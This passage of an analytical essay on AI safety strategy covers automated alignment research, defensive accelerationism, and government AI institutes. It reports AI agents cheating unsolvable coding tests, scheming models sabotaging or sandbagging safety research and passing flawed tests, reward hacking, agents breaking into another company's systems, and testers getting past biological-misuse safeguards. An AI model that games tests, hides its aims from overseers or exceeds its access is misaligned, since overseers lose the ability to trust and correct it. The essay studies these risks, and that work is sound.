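MIRI objects that the hard part is checking the AI's work. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people cannot tell from inspecting an AGI's output whether its consequences will be good. If an AI's proposal for aligning a superintelligence is simple enough for people to verify, they could probably have found something like it themselves. Otherwise, they have to trust the AI, but the research was supposed to establish whether they can.

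OpenAI had an answer to this before Superalignment existed. Its 2022 document on its approach to alignment research, which prompted MIRI's challenge to other developers, was based on the belief that evaluating such research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. This is often true in other fields. A mathematician can follow a proof they would never have found, so the first half of MIRI's dilemma needs more argument. The dispute is over how much alignment research resembles a proof in this respect.

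Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge much of the work on making models more capable by whether a number went up. They judge normal science, such as biology, using experiments and mathematics, and have a good record of doing so. They judge conceptual research, such as philosophy, mostly by thinking about the argument, and their record there is much weaker. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science. He would automate that part first, then use the huge amount of research it yields to test ways of checking the conceptual part.

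He is somewhat reassured that a lot of money will go into the problem, since every company hoping to automate skilled work needs to be able to check it. This reassurance is limited, because AI that improves models may arrive well before AI that does reliable science in general. A rising score is the easiest kind of result to check. A failed attempt to make a model more capable also does little harm, and the researchers can try again.

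Bowkis and colleagues argue this last point further. Experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the ether, but alignment researchers cannot safely wait for such a correction, because the decisive experiment would be to release a dangerous system and see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the dangerous system. By this argument, even Carlsmith's "normal science" relies on a judgement that no experiment has checked.

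The paper deliberately assumes that the agents are not sabotaging anything, but their errors could still be harder to find than those in human research. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that human researchers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models from spring 2026 already produced misleading work on hard tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given coding problems that had no solution, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

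Researchers can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct results. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and they run ten tests. An honest model passes every test, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that lets any schemer pass. Ten passes then lower the probability only to about 1.3%, and another hundred tests built on the same assumption would barely lower it further. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions too, and they can produce reports much faster than people can look for the common flaw.

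Developers' main reply is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI. In a debate, for instance, two models argue over an answer until the dispute comes down to a point small enough for a person to settle. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, helped invent debate but has doubts about it. Some of the small points will still be matters of judgement, and current versions of debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors may be correlated. Carlsmith gives the example that, even with AI assistance, ordinary online workers might never be able to judge new research in string theory.

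The objection can be partly tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest letting non-experts supervise work that experts can grade afterwards. OpenAI's 2023 idea of training misaligned models on purpose is similar. If reviewers regularly missed planted errors in work only slightly beyond them, developers would have a strong reason not to hand safety research over to AI. Good results would be weaker evidence, because dangerous errors may look different from planted ones.

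A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, could sabotage its safety research or deliberately do it less well than it can. Carlsmith suggests that scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, that developers might detect and remove it, or that they might get good research from AIs that are still scheming. He finds the last option frightening because people would have to recognise good work from an AI they cannot trust at all. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which makes developers less likely to succeed in detecting and removing scheming. The first step of the plan depends on scheming being absent, which also becomes harder to confirm.

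### Time to use the research

Carlsmith concludes that there is a "real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure is plausible at every stage. The most serious of his worries may be the least technical one, that a company could have a trustworthy AI researcher and still not give it enough time or computing power before the next model arrives.

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. OpenAI's figures do not show how much of the other work concerned safety. But the restriction left little computing power idle for alignment researchers to use, so a developer following this plan would have to reserve some for them in advance, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023.

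The research might also find that no available method works. Bowkis and colleagues set this case aside because the developer would at least know that it had failed. Carlsmith thinks automated research would still be valuable, since it could supply the evidence needed to persuade people to stop, or to wait for the enhanced human researchers that MIRI's leaders favour. By then the developer would own a system capable of top-level research, and its competitors would probably be only months behind. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped such findings would let the company and others "plan appropriately", but did not say what the plan would be.

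## Defensive accelerationism: making defence outpace attack

If nobody solves alignment in time, people will have to live alongside dangerous AI systems. One response is to strengthen the things those systems might attack. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023).

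The name is a reply to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want faster technological progress in general. Buterin agrees with much of this. He thinks that even a ten-year delay in technology does enormous harm, and says he argues for slowing anything only reluctantly. But he does not trust that the pursuit of profit will lead to the right technologies, and he regards AI as a new type of mind that could displace humans as the planet's dominant species.

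### The balance between attack and defence

The balance between attack and defence compares how easy it is to harm people with how easy it is for them to protect themselves. A rough measure is the cost of preventing an attack divided by the cost of mounting it, though Buterin gives no formula. If a hospital must spend £10,000 to stop an intrusion that costs a hacker £100, the balance favours attack.

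Buterin ties defence to decentralisation because he thinks each makes the other possible. Switzerland can leave much power to its cantons and still survive among stronger neighbours, partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people need a powerful protector, and a protector who can stop everyone else is hard to remove. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), a translation of his sequel *d/acc: one year later*, adds that a central authority can itself be the source of danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization's long refusal to accept that the coronavirus spread through the air.

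In the sequel he also considers what happens if people drop one part of the programme. Decentralised progress without defence leaves a constant risk of disaster. Defence without decentralisation leads towards schemes in which everyone wears a recording device that machines monitor. Defence without progress gives up the benefits of growth and is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

He sorts defensive technologies into four classes. Two protect the physical world, one at large scales and the other at microscopic scales. The other two protect information and differ in whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. They usually can when someone hacks a wallet but often can't when someone spreads a disputed claim.

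| Class | What it protects | One of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Supplies and communications | Starlink's satellite internet, which helped to keep Ukraine connected during the war |
| Biological defence | People's health | Cleaning indoor air with filters and far-ultraviolet light |
| Cyber defence | Computers, money and private data | A cryptographic proof that someone is a citizen of a country, without revealing which citizen |
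| Information defence | People's judgement | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them |

The last three correspond to ways Buterin thinks an AI might take over the world: releasing a plague, hacking computers or persuading people.

The sequel describes how several modest defences could work together in an epidemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and prediction markets give early warning, pocket air testers receive an update for the new virus, and about 60% of people take basic precautions. Buildings already filter their air. If each case would lead to R₀ others without any defences, filtration prevents a share f of infections and precautions prevent a share p of the rest, then each case leads to

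R = R₀(1 − f)(1 − p)

others, and the epidemic shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose that R₀ is 3, filtration prevents half of infections and precautions prevent 36% of the rest. R is then 0.96. Filtration alone would leave it at 1.5 and precautions alone at 1.92, so neither would be enough. This is the attraction of layered defence, since no layer has to be very good. But if the next virus has an R₀ of 6, the same defences leave R at 1.92 and the epidemic grows.

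### A lead that people have to renew

The virus example suggests that the core of d/acc assumes indefinite management. Buterin names no event after which the world could stop defending itself. In his account of technological history, one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, provided people make the effort. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He expects this pattern to continue as technology advances. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, similarly calls safety from powerful technology a "fundamental recurring challenge" in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024).

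Switzerland is a slightly misleading model in this respect, because its mountains need no maintenance, whereas air filters clog and software needs patches. The durable defensive lead that Convergence Analysis described would also need constant upkeep.

Buterin accepts that some mistakes would be permanent. He thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, and that AI could let a small elite control a country indefinitely. This is why his proposals for superintelligence differ from the rest of the programme.

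### Liability and the soft pause

After Buterin's first essay, people in AI safety told him that d/acc would be a fine plan if the world had fifty years. They said it might have only three years until AGI and another three until superintelligence, which is too little time to build the defences unless somebody also slows down the dangerous technology. Buterin called this the most compelling counterargument he had heard. He admitted that he had offered no specific way to slow anything down, but his sequel proposes two.

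The first is legal liability, which he likes because it is "a very general-purpose approach that avoids overfit", as quoted by Bitcoinist. A rule overfits if it suits only the technology of its day. California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for a reported $6 million. Liability doesn't require such a threshold, because it applies to whoever caused the harm.

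Buterin would first hold users liable, to encourage them to choose AI that extends their own thinking over AI that acts independently. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that build or supply the AI. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have owed damages if the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July had used those systems to seriously harm others. This seems hard on a victim, but it would give every computer owner a reason to secure their equipment.

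Liability can't deter everyone. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and they are largely immune from lawsuits. A company can also lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, and nobody could sue it after human extinction.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would add a global "soft pause" button. Windows Central quotes him as wanting the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

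One version would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but leave consumer devices alone.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each issue a digital signature every week.
3. The hardware runs only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so nobody can keep one data centre running without keeping them all running.

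The fourth step prevents governments from quietly exempting their own armed forces. The second step lets any one of the three bodies stop the world's AI data centres. This makes a pause easy to start in an emergency, but a body could also threaten to withhold its signature for unrelated reasons.

The button would also take years to become effective because most existing hardware lacks such a chip, so installation would have to start well before the emergency. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year and all new industrial hardware had the chip, older hardware would fall to 10% of the total after about 3.3 years and to 1% after about 6.6. Ignoring consumer devices, the button could cut computing power by 90% at the first point and by 99% at the second.

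Better algorithms would undermine the pause, as they would MIRI's training ceiling. If each year's improvements cut the computing power needed by two-thirds, they would make up for a 90% reduction in about two years, though research would presumably slow with so few machines to run experiments on. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could five years earlier, and wants people to use the extra time to build defences.

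The politics may be harder than the engineering. Coinlive reported that one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, which the critic thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a state that believed it was winning would agree to the chips. Such a state would give up less under the soft pause than under MIRI's halt, since the pause restricts nothing until somebody uses it and lasts two years at most.

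### Merging with AI as the long-run answer

Buterin does not expect defensive technology to protect unaided humans from superintelligence forever. He thinks that unless a world government can stop every small group with a few chips, somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that no humans "using tools with their hands" could hold their own against it.

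He considered two common answers and rejected both. One is to let a single trusted body build superintelligence first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act. He ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather give one group a ten-year head start or delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample of humanity, and many presumably share his dislike of central control, but the result held whether the group was a company, a government or an international body.

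The other answer is to keep many AIs in balance, so that none can dominate. Buterin saw how much work this takes with Ethereum, whose users ran several competing programs to keep the network decentralised. One program, Prysm, still had more than 70% of the network until a deliberate campaign brought its share below 45%. A self-improving superintelligent AI might pull ahead too quickly for such a campaign to work, and even a stable balance could leave humans as the AIs' pets.

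Buterin's own long-run answer is for humans to merge with AI, which he calls a happy path. People would begin with tools they steer continuously, such as drawing programs in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together. Brain–computer interfaces would then cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include improving the brain biologically and eventually running human minds on computers. Sutskever reached a similar conclusion about brain implants but disliked it.

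Merging with AI would end one danger, because humans would no longer be at the mercy of a much cleverer kind of mind. Like most decisive exits, it is irreversible. It would not end conflict between enhanced people, or between them and AIs that had not merged with anyone. Buterin jokes that uploaded minds would be the ultimate defence against physical harm, since people could keep backups. But a hacker could kill, copy or alter a person who lives on a computer, so cyber defence would matter more than ever. D/acc as a whole therefore combines indefinite management with an exit from one particular danger, and Buterin admits that the later stages of that exit "get weird".

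### Buterin's quarrel with the good racers

Buterin's views on concentrated power have hardened. In May 2026 he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). That November he published *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander. Alexander had argued against SURA, the unilateral stop that Häggström favours. He wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which the safety-minded companies race as far ahead as they can, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe.

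Buterin concludes that this and the openly nationalist case for winning the race "amount to basically the exact same thing", despite the difference in tone. His objection uses a principle he learned from Alexander. In a dispute, people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as reasoned debate, over methods that work equally well for everyone, such as force. A technological lead helps a company with bad aims as much as one with good aims.

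According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), the later part of the essay argues that if several groups adopted plan C, each would see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the plan would turn into another race. D/acc does better when many groups adopt it, since the world is safer if everyone improves their defences than if only some people do. Those defences might still be too weak, however, and Alexander's plan is meant for a world in which they are.

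EconoTimes also describes Buterin's idea of a "transparent sandbox", which would store parts of a model's weights in different jurisdictions so that no single organisation held the whole model. He has some sympathy for companies that publish their weights, because countries would otherwise depend on a few firms. These two ideas conflict, since anybody can download a complete published model. He says he has medium confidence in everything he says there.

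### Resilience without a decisive moment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, support some of the same policies but start from very different assumptions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They expect the full effects to take decades, because building useful products with a method takes much longer than inventing it, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. They see no single moment at which humanity either wins or loses control.

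Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning that people should prepare before harm occurs so that they can limit the damage and recover. Against phishing, for example, they would put defences in email filters, browsers and bank checks, which have more context than the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a thief, so they expect safeguards inside the model to achieve little. They also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because they think this creates single points of failure and leaves everyone else less prepared.

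Buterin rejects the view that AI is just another technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor would see his soft pause as a drastic measure against a speculative danger. But both sides favour many overlapping defences over one powerful guardian, and a city can improve its ventilation without deciding who is right about superintelligence. OpenAI's principles draw on the same idea in calling for society as a whole to strengthen its defences.

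The argument about slow adoption applies less to attackers than to defenders. A criminal can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need a year to approve a change to its software. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, their defences will also be slow to improve, and "normal technology" may be quite dangerous in the meantime.

### Whether superintelligence favours attack

Defenders have to block every route to catastrophe, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose an AI could cause a catastrophe through any of three routes, and defenders have a 90% chance of blocking each. If the chances are independent, defenders have about a 73% chance of blocking all three. A superintelligence may also find routes that nobody thought to defend. Yudkowsky's argument about alignment also applies here, since people can't discover those routes by losing to a superintelligence and trying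 again.

Buterin's best reply is that defences also reduce the danger from weaker systems and give people more time to prepare for stronger ones. Secure software, clean air and a well-informed public raise the level of capability at which AI becomes an existential threat. A capable enough AI could still overcome them, which is presumably why he adds the pause and the merger. A failure of defence in one area also need not be fatal. Nuclear weapons have favoured attack since 1945, and states have relied on deterrence instead, though deterrence may have no effect on an AI that does not fear retaliation.

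### Who pays for defence

Many defences are public goods, which benefit people who haven't paid for them. When an office owner cleans the building's air, this also protects everyone the workers would have infected on the way home, but the owner gets nothing for that. People will therefore buy too little defence if it is left to the market. Buterin's first essay called for deliberate choices about which technologies to build but did not say how to change the incentives.

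Some of the funding so far came from an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, which led to Balvi, a fund that supports research against airborne diseases. Balvi has paid for work on far-ultraviolet light, vaccines, masks and cheap tests, and it requires the projects to be open source. Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies, set up a defensive acceleration programme, which 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, mentioned in its 2024 interview with Buterin. Start-ups can raise money for security products that companies will buy, but investors have much less reason to fund cleaner air in a poor city's schools.

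Buterin has worked on a mechanism called quadratic funding, which matches donations so that broad support counts for more than large gifts. If donors give amounts cᵢ, the project receives

total = (Σ √cᵢ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project that receives $1 from each of a hundred people gets $10,000, while a project that receives $100 from one person gets only $100. Somebody else has to supply the other $9,900. Buterin accepts the criticism that the method turns into a popularity contest and neglects useful projects that the public never sees. His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time, then uses competing AI models to extend their judgements to the thousands of comparisons they have no time to make. He prefers small comparisons because people are bad at large ones. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000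 or 200,000.

Most leading projects in the fields he cares about, including vaccines and brain–computer interfaces, were still proprietary in 2025. He sees this as a problem because the public may not trust a closed medical device or brain implant, and because the companies concentrate on beating each other.

One critic asked whether d/acc's incentives could last for generations. D/acc relies on people choosing to build defensive technology and admiring others who do, and its current supporters will die long before 2200. A culture can outlive its founders, as religions, democracy and markets have done for centuries, but money, law or ritual sustained those institutions. Liability rules and building codes would probably last longer than admiration, though any later government could repeal them.

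### The defender's window

Governments and companies have taken up the idea most seriously in cybersecurity. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large banks, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI could speed up attacks faster than defenders could respond, and the trade press reported that attacks could surge within months (Abdullahi, 2026).

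OpenAI's blueprint of 21 October called the present a "defender's window", a brief period when advances in AI can give defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. The company wants governments to require developers, the services that run models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants them to fix decades-old problems, such as weak access controls and neglected maintenance. The duty on users resembles Buterin's idea of liability for hijacked equipment.

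OpenAI's *Defense Factory* gives two reasons why defenders have the advantage. They can have AI agents inspect the source code they are defending, and they can use frontier models while many attackers rely on weaker ones with published weights. An illustrative chart, not based on measurements, shows defences catching up with the frontier and then having to keep rising with it, which takes continuing effort, according to the page. The second advantage lasts only while models with published weights lag behind the frontier. Many of the strongest of these models are Chinese, so by Amodei's estimate of the American lead, the advantage probably lasts 6 to 12 months for each new level of ability.

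OpenAI and Buterin disagree about what keeps people safe during that time. OpenAI's window depends on developers keeping control of strong models until defenders have used them. Buterin worries about everyone else depending on those developers. Publishing the weights would give a small country's defenders the best tools, but its attackers would get them at the same time.

Speed alone does not help defenders, even if both sides gain equally. Suppose that attackers find a given flaw at a rate of a per year and defenders at a rate of d, both at random, and that defenders need a time τ to install a fix after finding it. The chance that they fix the flaw before attackers find it is

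d/(a + d) × e^(−aτ)

If a is 1, d is 3 and a fix takes a month, the chance is about 69%. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws but a fix still takes a month, the chance falls to about 33%. It returns to 69% if fixes also become ten times faster and take three days. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay with agents that continuously find, confirm and repair flaws. In a recent effort, more than 250 of its staff treated work on its vulnerabilities as an emergency. OpenAI cautions that marking a report as completed does not mean that anyone independently verified the repair. A company can shorten the delay in its own systems more easily than it can get customers to install updates.

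### What happened in autumn 2026

The best news for defenders came from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. On 22 October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, took 20 person-years.

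In cybersecurity, a proof comes closest to giving defenders the kind of advantage that mountains give Switzerland. Ordinary testing shows only that nobody has found a flaw yet, so a cleverer attacker may still find one. If a proof shows that a program can't make a certain kind of memory error, no attacker can cause that error, however clever. But the guarantee covers only what the proof states. One of the results applies only to single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, with inputs up to a set size. When programmers change the code, they need a new proof. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software in use, though securing the most widely used libraries would set attackers back a great deal.

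The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on 24 November. According to CyberScoop, the agency said the rise had begun in September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen.

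These two reports measure different things, so they can't show which side is winning. The proofs show that AI can make strong defences much cheaper to produce. The British report suggests attackers are succeeding against people who haven't adopted existing defences. Buterin's programme puts most of its effort into inventing and funding better defences, but this evidence suggests that getting people to use them deserves at least as much effort. The evidence also favours his liability proposal, which would make it expensive to neglect defences. A rise in reported attacks may partly reflect better detection, but the agency's description of cheaper and more persistent attacks fits what the signatories of the August letter feared.

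Cryptography was a harder case, because users could follow every recommended practice and still be exposed. In 2023, Buterin hoped it would preserve privacy online even as surveillance spread elsewhere. By October 2026 he was warning that AI could weaken the cryptographic systems behind digital money and private messages, according to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Mowshowitz reported that in early December the US government and eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid change to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that these methods are unbreakable either. Verifying that a library implements a cipher correctly gives no protection if an AI finds a way to break the cipher itself.

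## Government AI institutes: mandates without an end date

Defenders need to know what a new model can do before attackers get it, and they can't always rely on the company selling it to tell them. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to find out for themselves. The most important are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the European Union's AI Office. None has a date or a condition for finishing its work.

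### What each institute may do

The British government launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its stated mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Staff would test advanced systems, do basic safety research and share what they learned. The government said the institute was not a regulator. It is a research organisation within the science department. Because no Act of Parliament created it, ministers could close it without a vote. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, and it cannot delay a release.

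The US Department of Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It has no statutory basis either. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads tests for abilities that threaten national security and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses rival countries' systems and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

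ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, none of them hiring, that cover subjects from chemical and biological risks to the security of AI agents.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. The European Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, and the EU's AI Act made it responsible for supervising general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

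| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision, with a bill in Congress | Commission decision and AI Act |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €46.5 million at the start |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Six small teams | More than 125 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory |
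| Power to halt a model | None | None | Can take it off the European market |

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 to link such bodies. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its members, which do not include China, compare methods and test models together, but the network has no authority over them or any company.

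### Test, report, set standards, repeat

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and describes the usual testing cycle. A developer gives the centre a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see everything it can do. Experts from several government agencies may take part. The centre tells the developer what it found, which may lead to voluntary improvements, and informs the rest of the government. It can test the model again after release. Staff also turn what they learn into guidelines and standards, and the cycle starts again with the next model.

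By May the centre had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month since August 2024, when it signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The cycle can make models safer. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Expert testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for the second. Yet they got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A determined criminal can spend seven hours looking for a way round them, and the next model will need new safeguards, so this progress has not brought the testers' work closer to an end.

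The British and American institutes also depend on other people to act on what they find. For a dangerous model,

chance of stopping it = access × detection × action

where access is the chance that the institute sees the model in time, detection is the chance that it then recognises the danger, and action is the chance that somebody with the power to stop the model does so. Suppose these are 90%, 80% and 70%. The institute's work then leads to a halt in about half of all cases. If better tests halve the share of dangers that testers miss, the figure rises only to 57%. If somebody always acts on a warning, it rises to 72%. The figures are invented, but an institute whose warnings people often ignore may gain more from a reliable response than from better tests.

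Measurement sometimes leads to action. On 29 November 2026 the British institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks, and the next day he published their letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. But the committee, like the institute, can't halt a model, at least until Parliament gives ministers that power.

### Whether an open-ended mandate means anything

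Taken at face value, these mandates assume that AI risk will be managed indefinitely. They list activities but set no level of safety at which those activities would stop. The aim of minimising surprise has no natural end, because each new model could bring another surprise. The cycle also assumes that errors are recoverable.

The institutes' mandates may have no end date simply because governments nearly always write agencies' mandates without one. ABC News compares the institutes with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards. That agency's mandate has no end date either, and nobody would read it as a prediction about the future of driving. A government that expected researchers to solve alignment in ten years might still set up an institute with no end date, because officials could close it later.

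An open-ended mandate is weak evidence that a government expects to manage AI risk forever. Suppose that 95% of governments with that expectation would write an open-ended mandate, and so would 80% of those expecting the risk to end. A reader who thought the two expectations equally likely before seeing the mandate should then put the chance that the government expects to manage the risk forever at only 54%.

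Governments write an ending into a programme when they have one in mind. In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign to eradicate smallpox. The goal was to have no more cases, which anyone could check. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and closed the campaign. Two laboratories still keep the virus and inspectors still visit them, so some work continues even after eradication. Nobody has proposed a comparable test for the end of AI risk. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and governments usually set up taskforces for temporary problems. Replacing it with an institute suggests that ministers had come to expect the work to take a long time.

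Dates in the institutes' laws and budgets could count against this reading. When Britain founded its institute, it promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Of these governments, Britain came closest to setting an end condition with this promise, but the condition concerns the amount of public money, and the government did not describe what would make the work unnecessary.

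The American bill has dates too. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee unanimously approved a measure to put the centre into law, with $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know how much the centre would need. That uncertainty suggests the dates are an ordinary funding term, because legislators who thought the problem would be over by 2032 would presumably have some idea of what solving it would cost. Congress also routinely keeps funding programmes after their authorisation expires.

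The EU's AI Act requires the most detailed review. By August 2028, the Commission must evaluate how the AI Office is working, including whether it has enough powers and whether it should get more resources. The Act also gives the Commission certain rule-making powers for five years at a time, but these renew automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. The EU has no procedure for deciding that the office's work is done.

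The dates rule out the possibility that the governments had a definite ending in mind and left it out of the mandates, since a review would be the obvious place to check progress towards it. None of this evidence settles what ministers privately expect.

### What changed with the names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but that it would focus more on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was deeply concerned that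 ministers had explicitly excluded bias from the security institute's scope.

Kyle was mostly right about the research on extreme risks. The institute's staff still study whether AI agents might secretly pursue their own aims, and they published research on automated alignment after the renaming. The institute did lose work on everyday harms, such as an unfair system refusing someone a loan or a job.

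The American change went further. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it industry's main point of contact for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

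That phrase matters for the question of how AI risk ends. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds security flaws, but they can't demonstrate that a future model will escape human control until one does, or comes close. By MIRI's argument, that may be too late to learn from. In practice, the centre can do some work on this risk. Its agent security team assesses reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and its researchers have written about models that cheat on evaluations. But a director could cite the mandate to cut that work.

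The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre added the new term to its name that autumn, presumably because of the order. Its tasks hardly changed. NIST's current page repeats, almost word for word, the list that SSTI quoted in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The House bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

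The centre's staffing and reporting lines have changed more than its tasks. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

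NIST's careers page says the centre reports directly to the NIST director, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders have a harder time telling whether either has, because the reports are no longer public.

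A mandate without an end date does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out. The American centre has the same tasks as last year, but it is less certain who is in charge.

### The Manchester Compact

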